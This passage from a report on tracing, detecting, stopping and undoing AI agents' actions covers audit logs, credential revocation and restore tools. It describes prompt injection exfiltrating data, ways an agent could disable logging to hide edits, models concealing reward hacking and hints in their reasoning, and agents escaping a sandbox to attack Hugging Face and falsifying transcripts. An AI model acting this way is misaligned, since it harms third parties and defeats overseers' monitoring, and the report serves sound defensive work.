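- The event may follow a model response closely, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- A file name, web address or command in the response may reappear in the event.

If the model outputs a command to read customers.csv and a child process of the agent opens that file 200 milliseconds later, all three clues agree. Zheng and colleagues write that the clues together establish causes "definitively", which seems too strong, since they also call the method heuristic. An agent could schedule a job for midnight. The system's scheduler would start the job, so its process wouldn't descend from the agent, and it would start long after the model's response. Only the text of the command would connect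 the job to the response, and the filter might already have discarded the event.

In one test, the researchers told a coding agent to download and build a program whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent followed the hidden prompt and sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded the whole sequence, from opening the web page to sending the file, and condensed 521 events into 37. A log of tool calls might have contained only a successful command.

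The researchers also measured how much AgentSight slowed the coding agent Claude Code on three tasks, running each three times with the recorder and three times without it:

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

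The average overhead is 2.9%, the basis for the paper's claim of less than 3%. This is small, but the measurement is rough. Model response times vary between runs, and with three runs a difference of about a second could easily be chance. The test also covered a single agent on one server, so it doesn't show the overhead on a machine that runs hundreds of agents.

This kind of recording works only on machines that the company controls. If the complaints agent ran on a provider's managed platform, the shop couldn't install AgentSight underneath it. If an agent used an unusual encryption library, AgentSight would need a new hook to read its conversation with the model. Zheng and colleagues describe the points at which they record as tamper-proof, but an agent with administrator rights on the machine could stop the recorder.

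### What the cloud providers log by default

The provider's audit log is the hardest record for an agent to avoid, because the provider writes it when a request arrives. Whether the provider logs a request by default depends on whether the request goes to the control plane or the data plane.

AWS CloudTrail records control-plane requests as management events. According to AWS's *How CloudTrail works*, every new account automatically has a history of the past 90 days of these events in each region, which the customer doesn't have to pay for or protect from changes. Each event includes the identity that made the request, the action, its parameters and the response. To keep events for longer, the customer creates a trail, which delivers them as files to a storage bucket. AWS keeps those files indefinitely unless the customer sets a different rule.

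CloudTrail doesn't record data-plane requests, which it calls data events, unless the customer turns on logging for them. This logging costs extra, and data events never appear in the free 90-day history. CloudTrail does record DynamoDB's control-plane requests by default, so if the complaints agent deleted the whole customer table, the shop would find an entry without having set anything up. If the agent emptied the table one customer at a time, or changed a single address, the shop would find no entry unless it had already turned on data-event logging.

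CloudTrail records calls to AWS's own interface, so it also doesn't capture queries that programs send directly to a database, even with data events switched on. Programs usually query PostgreSQL this way, even when AWS hosts the database. PostgreSQL can log these queries itself, but by default it doesn't log statements that succeed.

AWS's gateway for agents follows the same pattern. Creating or changing an AgentCore gateway is a management event, but the requests that pass through it are data events, which CloudTrail records only if the customer creates a trail by hand. AWS's *Enable CloudTrail data event logging for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway resources* warns that a busy gateway could produce thousands of entries in a short time. CloudTrail also redacts the contents of the requests and responses, according to AWS's *Understanding Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway CloudTrail events*.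 The shop could see that a request passed through the gateway, but would have to find the new address elsewhere.

Microsoft's Azure Monitor and Google Cloud Audit Logs divide events in similar ways. Azure's activity log records the creation, change and deletion of resources. Requests inside a resource, such as reading a stored file, go into resource logs, which Azure doesn't keep until the customer chooses where to send them. Google records administrative changes, and customers can't switch this off. By default, it doesn't record data access, except in BigQuery, its service for analysing large data sets.

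| Service | Recorded without set-up | Recorded only once switched on | Usual retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS CloudTrail | Management events | Data events | 90 days in the free history, indefinitely in a trail |
| Azure Monitor | Changes to resources | Resource logs, including most reads and writes of data | 90 days for the activity log, set by the customer for resource logs |
| Google Cloud Audit Logs | Administrative changes | Reads and writes of data, except in BigQuery | 400 days for administrative changes, 30 days for data access |

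The providers have sensible reasons for these defaults. A shop may create a table once and then read it a million times a day, so logging every data request could cost a lot and might never be useful. But the defaults suit companies that mainly worry about somebody changing their infrastructure. Much of an agent's ordinary work is on the data plane, and if a company turns on logging later, the log won't include earlier requests.

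Records also arrive late. AWS says that a trail delivers events about five minutes after the request on average, but doesn't guarantee this. The security firm Tracebit notes that the usual figure was 15 minutes until AWS changed its documentation in March 2023. In five minutes the complaints agent could finish all four steps and start on the next customer. If a trail can't reach its storage bucket, for instance because the bucket's permissions are wrong, CloudTrail keeps trying for 30 days, so entries may arrive weeks later or never. The same event can also arrive twice, so anyone counting an agent's edits first needs to remove duplicate entries, which share an event identifier.

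### Which agent acted, and for whom

An audit log can record only the identity that the credentials belong to. If the complaints agent and the billing software use the same service account, their entries show the same name. The shop might tell the two programs apart by network address or time of day, but this fails when both run on the same machine and edit the same table.

When an agent uses an employee's login, the log records its actions under the employee's name. Suppose Maria in customer service asks the agent to deal with a complaint, and an address is changed under her login. The log doesn't show whether she changed it herself, told the agent to change it, or asked for something else and got an edit she never wanted. If the shop disciplines people based on such entries, she may be blamed for the agent's mistake.

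Giving each agent its own identity solves the first problem. The shop can then tell the complaints agent from the billing software in the log, and can withdraw the agent's access without stopping the billing software. To solve the second, the record must name both the agent and the person it was working for. Some login systems can issue a token that contains both names. On AWS, a program that takes on a role also supplies a name for the session, which CloudTrail records, so the customer tool could put the agent's name there. But the program chooses that name, so unless an access rule restricts the choice, a faulty or malicious program could enter another agent's name.

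Even when an agent has a separate identity, the last record in the chain may not show it. In the table of five records above, the gateway's record shows "complaints", while the audit log shows "customer-tool". If ten agents use the same tool, all their edits appear in the audit log under the tool's role, and the shop needs the gateway's record to tell them apart. CloudTrail can also log the use of AgentCore's agent identities and of the vault that holds their tokens, which would help to show which agent obtained which credential. However, AWS's *Logging data events* classes these as data events, which CloudTrail doesn't log until the customer enables them.

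A name in the log doesn't show who was responsible either. If hidden text in the complaint told the agent to change the address, the correct log entry is still "complaints agent". The customer who wrote the complaint appears only in the text the agent read, not in the cloud provider's records. The trace is the natural place to look for that text, if someone turned on prompt recording.

### Altered and missing records

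A record is of little use if the agent it describes can edit it. The trace is the most vulnerable to this because the agent's own software writes it. If the complaints agent can run commands on its machine, it may be able to change a trace stored there. Sending each span to a separate system immediately protects the spans already sent, but the agent's software could still send false ones later.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a research system in which a layer outside the model's control runs the tools and keeps the records. This layer saves what an agent is about to do before sending the request, and saves the result afterwards. If the machine crashes in between, the record marks the outcome as unknown, and the system neither assumes that nothing happened nor blindly resends the request. This is more informative than a trace that only gets an entry when a call returns. Zhang cautions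 that an administrator with direct access to the system's database can alter the records, and that even a complete set doesn't prove that the outside service behaved honestly.

CloudTrail has an optional feature that reveals changes to the files in a trail. It relies on hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same one. Each hour, CloudTrail writes a digest file, which lists the log files it delivered in that hour and the hash of each. The digest also contains the hash of the previous hour's digest. For hour *n*, with log files L₁ to Lₖ and the hash function H, the digest is roughly

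Dₙ = [H(L₁), …, H(Lₖ), H(Dₙ₋₁)]

AWS signs each digest with a private key that customers and their agents don't have. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

Suppose the agent gets access to the storage bucket and tries to hide something it did. If it edits the log file, the file's hash no longer matches the digest. If it deletes the file, the digest still lists it. It could write a new digest to match, but it can't produce AWS's signature. If it deletes the digest as well, the next hour's digest still refers to the deleted one. Somebody has to run the check to notice any of this, and the check doesn't restore the lost entries.

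AWS says CloudTrail's log file validation helps customers verify that log files "have remained unchanged since CloudTrail delivered them". If data events were off when the agent changed the address, CloudTrail had no entry to deliver, so every hash and signature will be valid even though the edit is missing. A successful check shows only that nobody has tampered with the delivered files, but it can easily give the impression that the log is complete.

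An agent could therefore hide its edits more effectively by switching off data event logging first, making the edits and switching logging back on. Both settings changes are management events, so they would appear in the free history, which customers can't alter and which doesn't depend on any trail. The shop would know that somebody had switched off the log for ten minutes, but not what happened in that time. It can prevent this by not giving its agents permission to change trails. An organisation-wide trail is safer still, because member accounts can't modify or delete it.

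Comparing independent records can reveal some of the missing events. If the database's change log contains an edit to customer 4711 and CloudTrail contains no request for it, either logging was off or the entry was lost. The comparison cannot reveal events that are missing from both records.

### Why the agent acted

Some vendors claim to record more than an agent's actions. In its brochure for Agent Rewind, Rubrik says the product captures an agent's inputs, memory, prompts and tool use, so that customers know "what happened, when, and why". Rubrik also promises to trace each action to its root cause, but the brochure doesn't describe a test of this claim. "Why" could mean either the text the model received or the reasons the model gave.

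A full trace can show that the complaint contained the words "please send everything to 21 Mill Lane", that the model received those words, and that its next output was a call to update_customer. This is often enough for a person to guess the cause. But the model also received its standing instructions, the customer's history and perhaps dozens of earlier messages, any of which could have contributed. The order of events alone doesn't show which of these inputs made the difference.

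The shop can test a guess by running the model again. It sends the recorded prompt 20 times with the suspicious sentence and 20 times without it, with no tools connected, and counts how often the model asks for the edit. It needs many runs because the same prompt can produce different outputs. If the counts are 18 and 1, the sentence very probably mattered. If they are 18 and 17, something else in the prompt was enough to cause the edit. The test requires the full text of the prompt, the same version of the model and the same settings. OpenTelemetry has fields for all of these, but it leaves out the text by default, and providers eventually retire old models.

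A model's stated reasons are weaker evidence than the record of its actions. Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and an agent can also produce an explanation when asked later. The model generates both, just as it generates the tool call. An explanation given afterwards may be only a plausible story about the record. After Replit's coding agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database, it was wrong even about whether the data could be restored.

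Reasoning written before the action could be more informative, since the model may use it to reach its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, very probably because of the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the other cases, the reasoning gave a different route to the answer.

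The complaints agent is in a similar situation, because hidden text in a complaint works like a hint. The agent might follow that text while writing that the customer seems to have moved house. A reader of the trace would find a sensible reason for the edit and could well not investigate further.

The experiment used questions that a model can answer without much reasoning, and written reasoning may be more reliable when the model needs it to complete a hard task. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI report on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. The model often wrote openly in its reasoning what it was about to do. A second model caught 95% of the cheating when it could read this reasoning, and 60% when it had only the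 actions and final outputs.

That advantage may not last if developers train models on the content of their reasoning. When Baker and colleagues penalised the model for writing about cheating, it learned to keep cheating without mentioning it. A company that buys access to a model usually can't tell whether the developer trained it this way. The company may not get the original reasoning either, since some providers return only a summary. Developers have since replaced the models tested in both experiments, so the percentages may differ for those companies use now.

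The two results still suggest that if the agent's reasoning mentions an instruction hidden in the complaint, the shop has a strong lead, which it can confirm by running the prompt again without the instruction. The shop can't conclude that the complaint was harmless just because the reasoning doesn't mention such an instruction.

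## Detecting a fault and stopping the agent

The log of what the complaints agent did that morning is no use until someone notices that the delivery address is wrong. Nobody at the shop has time to read every entry, so either software has to pick out the ones that deserve attention or the shop has to wait for a complaint.

### How a record becomes an alarm

The simplest detector is a fixed rule. The shop could set an alarm for any refund above 100 dollars, any deletion of a table, or any use of the agent's credentials from an unfamiliar network address. Rules work from the first day, and staff can see why an alarm went off. But rules miss whatever their author didn't foresee. These would miss the mistaken 80-dollar refund because it is under the limit. Adding a rule to flag changes to customers' home addresses would mostly catch customers who had moved.

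Anomaly detection compares an agent's actions with its past behaviour. If the complaints agent normally edits 30 records an hour and suddenly edits 3,000, the software raises an alarm even though nobody wrote a rule about it. But one wrong edit among 30 doesn't stand out, and neither does a mistake the agent has made since its first day, which the software has learned as normal. Legitimate changes, such as new instructions or a new version of the model, can set off a burst of false alarms.

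A company can also have a second language model review what the agent does. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has an "auto-review" mode in which another model checks tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run. A reviewing model can take the reasons for an action into account. Given the complaint, the order history and the refund rules, it might detect that the shop owed the customer nothing. But it may misinterpret the same rule as the agent or be manipulated by the same hidden text, particularly if the agent uses the same model. It also receives only what the agent's software put in the trace.

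The people affected may also report a fault. The customer whose replacement went to the wrong house will probably write in, and she knows her correct address, which none of the shop's records contain. But complaints are slow, and only some of the people affected make them. A customer who receives 80 dollars by mistake has little reason to mention it.

The hardest fault to detect is a permitted action taken for a wrong reason. The request to change an address to 21 Mill Lane is the same whether the customer has moved or hidden text in the complaint caused the agent to make the change, so a detector that sees only the request can't distinguish the two cases. The shop could get more information by asking customers to confirm each new address, or by comparing the day's refunds with the day's returned goods every night. A fixed rule could then catch many of these faults, but only after the customer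 has answered or the comparison has run.

### A thousand false alarms a day

Even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. The detector catches 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones:

- True alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
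- Share of alarms that are true: 9.9 / 1,009.9 ≈ 1%

The detector catches 99% of harmful actions, but about 99 in 100 of its alarms are false because there are 100,000 times as many harmless actions as harmful ones. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, the company needs about 84 hours of work a day, or 10 to 11 people on eight-hour shifts.

Catching all ten harmful actions instead of 9.9 would hardly change this. To get one true alarm for every false one, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to 0.001%. It could also require two detectors to agree before raising an alarm. If both had the rates above and their errors were independent, the company would get about one false alarm a day and still catch 9.8 of the ten harmful actions. Their errors probably aren't independent, since an unusual but legitimate event, such as a product recall with 5,000 refunds, could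 set off both.

Combining signals can still work well. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, uses a language model to sort its security records into routine activity and signals worth investigating. SecurityBrief UK reports that correlating those signals exposed an intrusion in July 2026.

### How much an agent can do before it stops

The number of harmful actions an agent completes before a company stops it depends on its speed and on four delays:

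harmful actions before the stop = action rate × (record delay + detection time + decision time + time until access ends)

The record delay is the time before an action appears in the log the detector reads. Detection time runs from then until the alarm, and decision time from the alarm until somebody orders a stop. The last delay is the time before the order takes effect. Suppose a faulty agent makes two wrong edits a second:

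| Delay | Length | Wrong edits |
|---|---|---|
| Record delay | 5 minutes | 600 |
| Detection time | 1 minute | 120 |
| Decision time | 30 minutes | 3,600 |
| Time until access ends | 60 minutes | 7,200 |
| Total | 96 minutes | 11,520 |

CloudTrail's average delay is five minutes, so the agent would typically make 600 edits before a detector that relies on a trail could examine the first one. Reading requests at the gateway as they arrive would avoid that delay, but in this example it would prevent only about 5% of the damage. Stopping the agent automatically would eliminate the 30 minutes of decision time, but with the detector from the previous example, it would also interrupt harmless work about 1,000 times a day.

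Limiting the agent's speed reduces the damage from all four delays. At one edit a minute, the same 96 minutes would allow 96 wrong edits. If only some of the agent's actions are harmful, the formula should use only their rate. The formula also treats all harmful actions as equally harmful, but a single request to delete the customer database could do more harm than all 11,520 edits.

### Three ways to stop an agent

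The shop can end the agent's process, which stops the loop that sends prompts to the model. This doesn't recall requests the agent has already sent, and it may leave sub-agents and scheduled jobs running. Some platforms also automatically restart a program that stops unexpectedly.

The shop can instead block the agent's tool calls at the gateway. The block takes effect as soon as the gateway applies the new rule, and other agents can keep working. The blocked agent keeps running, and it can still reach the database through any route that bypasses the gateway.

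Withdrawing the agent's credentials blocks both routes if they depend on those credentials, wherever the agent is running. But cloud providers often issue temporary credentials that remain valid for a fixed period, and these can keep working after the order to stop.

On AWS, a program that takes on a role receives credentials that last one hour by default and up to 12 hours if an administrator allows it, according to a post on the AWS security blog. Other kinds of temporary credentials can last up to 36 hours. Ending the agent's process doesn't cancel its credentials, so a sub-agent with a copy could carry on. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* explains that AWS checks permissions again at every request. An administrator can therefore deny all permissions to credentials that are still valid, though the change may take a few minutes to work everywhere.

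AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a button that does this. It attaches a policy to the role that denies every action to anyone who took on the role before a certain time. AWS sets that time about 30 seconds in the future, to cover sessions that begin while the policy is still spreading through its systems. Later sessions aren't affected, so an agent that is still running and still allowed to take on the role can request new credentials and continue. To prevent that, the shop also has to end the process or withdraw the agent's right to use the role.

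The button stops everyone who is using the role. Revoking the sessions of the customer tool's role, for instance, would interrupt every agent that edits the database through that tool. AWS also lets administrators deny a single session by name or by "source identity", a label that a program sets when it takes on a role and can't change afterwards. The source identity stays the same if the program then takes on a second role, whereas the session name can change. Neither method can stop one agent alone if those agents all share one session of the customer tool.

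A policy based on the time of issue doesn't affect permanent keys, which the shop has to disable separately. Some resources, such as storage buckets, can have their own access policies, so the agent may still have access to a bucket after an administrator removes permissions from the agent's role. An explicit denial on the role overrides the bucket's policy.

Microsoft's Entra has a different weakness. According to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026), its access tokens are self-contained. A service checks a token's signature and contents without contacting Entra, so it can still accept the token after an administrator has revoked access. These tokens last an hour by default. In its instructions for cutting off a user, Microsoft says that the user can still reach applications that rely on these tokens until the token expires. An agent that works under an employee's login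 can keep its access for the same reason. Some applications also issue their own session tokens, which Entra can't revoke directly.

Microsoft's remedy is continuous access evaluation. Entra notifies the receiving service of events such as an account being disabled, and the service can then reject a token before it expires. Tokens in sessions that use this feature last up to 28 hours, because Microsoft relies on those events to end access.

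For software identities, Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* says the feature covers only requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface to data such as mail and files in Microsoft 365, and developers have to opt in. It doesn't cover managed identities, which Azure provides so that programs don't need to store a password or key. Microsoft warns that Azure caches the tokens for these identities and that changes to their roles can take "significant time" to process. A Microsoft employee, Sumarigo-MSFT (2024), said in a forum answer that the cache lasts around 24 hours. An agent taking two actions a second could take 172,800 actions in a full day, so a company that relies on a managed identity needs another way to stop the agent quickly.

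### What a stop leaves half done

Suppose the shop stops the complaints agent after its second step. The agent has changed the address and ordered the replacement, but the customer has received neither the e-mail nor the refund. The complaint is still marked as open, so an employee or another agent may pick it up and order a second replacement.

If the shop ends the process just after the agent sends the refund request, the payment service may have paid the money even though the trace contains no result. Staff have to check with the payment service before anyone tries again. A database can discard an unfinished group of changes on its own, but it can't undo anything already sent to the supplier or by e-mail.

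Withdrawing credentials has similar effects. SailPoint's *Continuous Access Evaluation*, which documents a connector between an identity product and Entra, states that long-running operations fail if someone disables the connector's identity while they run. If the failure leaves a list of accounts incomplete, collecting it again is easy, but a complaint left half settled takes more work to sort out.

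If the fault is a mistake that affects only refunds, the shop could block refunds and let the agent finish everything else. In an attack, blocking only refunds would be too risky. The shop should also copy the agent's memory and trace before ending the process, since it may need them to find out which complaints the agent had worked on.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet. Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's August technical report, and times are in UTC.

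| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual network activity. Responders trace it to a cyber evaluation, and on-call staff advise that they need not stop it. |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have gained administrator-level control of an internal server. They take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations. |
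| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual identity-related requests on its own systems. |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the evaluation. |
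| 20 July | OpenAI identifies its agents as the likely attackers and informs Hugging Face. |

The alarm of 27 June came two weeks before the attack. Responders found the right evaluation but let it continue, so the delay that mattered most was in deciding to stop it. Their choice is easier to understand because the agents had been assigned to attack software, which makes suspicious activity look normal. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

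The decision to stop the agents was slow on 19 July too. Responders began stopping the evaluation five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. Before they did, at 16:48, an agent created an administrator account, which responders deleted at 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours after they had begun stopping the evaluation. OpenAI has since told its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes of a page that the alarm is false. If that rule had been in force and someone had received a page at 12:03, the agents should have stopped before one of them created the account.

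Besides stopping the evaluation, responders had to rebuild several systems. On 20 July they also removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used to exchange messages. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the main model's family was shut down. The company's list of what it had to stop was evidently incomplete, because staff later found another version of the model, which they shut down on 29 July.

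Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI could identify the attackers from its own records alone. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company did not know whose they were. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its own agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. Both investigations had also found the same outside account.

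Three outside researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply by the morning of 12 July because many of the agents' runs had ended and the attack had produced little they could use. OpenAI didn't begin stopping the agents until a week later.

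Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they examined, so the record showed a different command from the one that ran. The deception was aimed at an automated scorer, and the researchers saw no sign that it was aimed at people. Still, a second model that reviewed only those transcripts could have approved commands that never ran.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring, in which a model reads agents' reasoning and actions, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. It also reports that in preliminary tests, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. OpenAI already knew the outcome of the incident when it made these claims, and it gives no false-alarm rate for either. Wijk and colleagues did not check OpenAI's report. The alarm of 27 June suggests that a page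 would have helped only if the people who received it had stopped the evaluation.

### The Medicare files

In June 2026, another internal OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from e-mails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. Dates are in Australian time.

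| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent retrieves public and non-public data from the portal. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident after a review of past agent runs. |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Agency staff see the e-mail during a daily check of the inbox. |
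| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a security flaw. |

Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI noticed. Its review covered "billions" of runs, and even one false alarm per million runs would produce 1,000 false alarms to investigate for every billion. The agency didn't complain early because it didn't know that anything had happened. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information, but that the agent had created a small test file on the server.

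OpenAI then took at least another 29 days to write to the agency. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the e-mail came 84 days after the first access. It went to a public address for security tips. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, said that staff checked that inbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. A real warning could easily get lost among them. Word reached the Prime Minister's office nine days after the e-mail.

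The exposure formula doesn't include this last delay, since it counts only the agent's own actions. But until the e-mail arrived, the agency had no reason to search its logs for the agent's requests or to close the flaw, which somebody else could have found in the meantime.

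## Restoring data and settings to an earlier state

After the shop stops the complaints agent, customer 4711 still has the wrong delivery address. To restore the old one, the shop needs a copy that the agent's edit didn't overwrite. Companies keep such copies in several forms, which differ in how far back they go and how much they restore at once.

### Where earlier states come from

A snapshot is a saved copy of data or settings at one moment. Storage systems usually copy only what has changed since the previous snapshot, which makes it practical to take one every few hours. If the shop takes a snapshot of its customer table at 2:00 and the agent edits the address at 9:14, the snapshot still contains the old address, 12 Mill Lane. Restoring it would undo the agent's mistake, but the shop would also lose every other change made to the table since 2:00.

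A continuous change log, in which the database records every change in order, fills this gap. To recover the state at 9:13:59, the software loads the last snapshot from before that time and replays the logged changes up to that second. Providers call this point-in-time recovery. The shop's database, DynamoDB, can restore data to any second in the past 35 days, but only if the customer had already switched the feature on. It writes the recovered data to a new table and leaves the live table unchanged. Replit also offers point-in-time recovery for its customers' live databases, with a window of seven days on its Core plan.

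Cloud storage services can also keep old versions of individual files. When versioning is on in Amazon S3, uploading a new price list under the same name as the old one keeps both, and an ordinary deletion only adds a marker that hides the file. An agent with permission to delete specific versions can still remove them permanently.

Many companies keep their cloud settings as code, in text files that describe the servers, databases and permissions they want. A program such as Terraform compares these files with the account and corrects any differences it finds. If an agent opened the customer database to the internet, staff could run the program again to close it. But the program only checks resources it manages, so it would probably miss an extra administrator account the agent had created. The files also don't contain the customers' data, so if the agent deleted the database, the program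 would create an empty one with the right settings.

Some services make a deleted resource unavailable immediately but keep its data for a set time so that the customer can recover it. AWS waits at least seven days before deleting an encryption key, because any data encrypted with that key, including backups, becomes unreadable without it. Railway, which hosts applications and databases, waits 48 hours before deleting a volume (a virtual disk). In August 2026, an automated reply in the forum thread *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026) told a customer trying to remove an unwanted volume that nobody could shorten this wait. This inconveniences such customers, but it presumably also prevents an agent with their credentials from deleting the data sooner.

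A waiting period helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. With a 48-hour wait, a volume that an agent deletes on Friday evening is gone by Monday morning. The waiting period also does not help if the agent overwrites every address in the database, because the volume still exists and the wait never starts.

### How much loss and delay a company can accept

Companies set two limits in advance. The recovery point objective is the largest amount of recent data they are prepared to lose, measured in time. The recovery time objective is the longest they are prepared to wait for the system to work again.

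Suppose the shop can accept losing one hour of changes and being without its customer table for four hours. It takes a snapshot every six hours, and customers and staff make about 40 changes an hour. The agent deletes the table at 11:30, and the last snapshot is from 6:00.

- Lost data: 5.5 hours × 40 = 220 changes
- Noticing the deletion and finding the snapshot: 45 minutes
- Copying back 300 GB at 4 GB a minute: 75 minutes
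- Checking the data and reopening: 30 minutes
- Total time: 150 minutes, or 2.5 hours

The shop meets its time limit but loses five and a half times as much data as it can accept. Hourly snapshots would limit the loss to less than an hour's changes. A change log that the database copies to safe storage every five minutes would reduce the loss to three or four changes at most, though replaying the log takes extra time.

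The calculation is different if nobody notices the mistake straight away. Suppose the agent makes a batch of wrong edits at 9:14 and the shop finds out 30 hours later. At 40 changes an hour, returning the whole table to 9:13 discards 1,200 later changes, nearly all of them correct, even with a perfect log of every second. More frequent snapshots wouldn't reduce this number. The shop would need to detect the mistake sooner, or reverse only the agent's edits.

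### Rubrik's Agent Rewind

Rubrik claims that its Agent Rewind can reverse an agent's edits without reversing other changes. In its launch post of 12 August, *When AI Agents Go Awry* (2025), Rubrik promised that the product "will" connect to platforms such as Microsoft Copilot Studio and Amazon Bedrock Agents, and invited readers to join a waiting list. In October Rubrik (2025) made Agent Rewind part of Rubrik Agent Cloud, a larger product that became generally available in February 2026, according to Virtualization Review's *Rubrik Agent Cloud Reaches GA with Policy Controls for Agent Prompts/Responses* (2026). A version for Anthropic's Claude Code and Claude Cowork followed in June. It includes snapshots of code repositories that Rubrik stores outside the repository, according to THE Journal's *Rubrik Brings Agentic AI to Its Flagship Cyber Resilience Platform* (2026).

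To correct the delivery address, Agent Rewind would first have to link the agent's action at 9:14 to the record of customer 4711. NAND Research's *Rubrik Agent Rewind*, an analyst's description of the product, says this works only with agents that expose their actions through an interface Rubrik can record. For those agents, the product stores each action with its time and the agent's identity. If the agent ran a script that connected directly to the database, there might be no recorded action to link.

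The next step is to choose a snapshot from before the edit. According to NAND Research, the product takes snapshots before agents act. Rubrik is less specific about the timing. In its launch post, it promises a return to a "safe and recent recovery point", and in Rubrik (2026) it offers to match the mistake with "a previous healthy snapshot". An ordinary nightly backup would fit both phrases. If the customer had corrected her address at 8:00, a snapshot from 2:00 would bring back her old address.

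The last step is to reverse only the agent's change. Rubrik promises in its brochure to do this "without affecting other changes". On its current product page, it promises to rewind "only what that agent touched", within minutes and with no data loss. These promises could differ. If Maria in customer service added a new phone number to the record at 11:00, rewinding everything the agent touched could restore the whole record to its earlier state, including the old phone number. Rubrik's two recovery examples from February 2026, a dropped database and deleted Salesforce records, are easy cases because nobody can edit a record while it is missing, so the restore has little later work to overwrite.

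According to the brochure, the product can restore files, databases, configurations and code from immutable snapshots (copies that nobody can alter) in Rubrik's existing backup system. The brochure doesn't explain how the product separates an agent's change from a colleague's change to the same record, or what happens when the two conflict. Selective reversal therefore remains a marketing claim, and neither the brochure nor the launch post cites an independent test. NAND Research describes the design without testing it. The brochure also warns that unreleased features "may not be made generally available on time or at all".

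### Work done after the mistake

Selective reversal is difficult because people keep working after an agent makes a mistake. HYCU's *AI Resilience Part 5*, a blog post by another backup firm, describes an agent that wrongly downgrades a sales opportunity in Salesforce. The sales team notices an hour later, but by then the account executive has added information about a customer meeting, and restoring the old value may overwrite it. The sales forecast has also recalculated, and a workflow in the project software Jira has moved staff to other work. Correcting the opportunity may not reverse either change. HYCU has a commercial interest in describing the problem, but it applies to every restore tool, including HYCU's own.

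*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) is a preprint that mainly proposes a scale for how reversible an agent's actions are, but it also includes recovery experiments on text files. An agent edited a file, and in some tests somebody else then edited either a different paragraph or the same line. Waghmare and Sufi tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit to test how to handle the later work.

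The simplest method restored the whole file from a copy saved before the agent's edit. A more cautious one restored the copy only if nobody had changed the file since the edit. The third was a three-way merge, which developers often use to combine their work. A program compares three versions of the file: before the agent's edit, just after it, and now. The first two versions show what the agent changed, and the last two show what other people have changed since. If the changes are in different places, the program can reverse the agent's and keep the rest. If they overlap, it stops and leaves the decision to a person.

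| After the agent's edit | Whole file restored | Restored only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Original returns | Original returns | Original returns |
| Somebody edits another paragraph | Later work lost | Nothing restored, later work kept | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| Somebody edits the same line | Later work lost | Nothing restored, later work kept | Nothing restored, later work kept |

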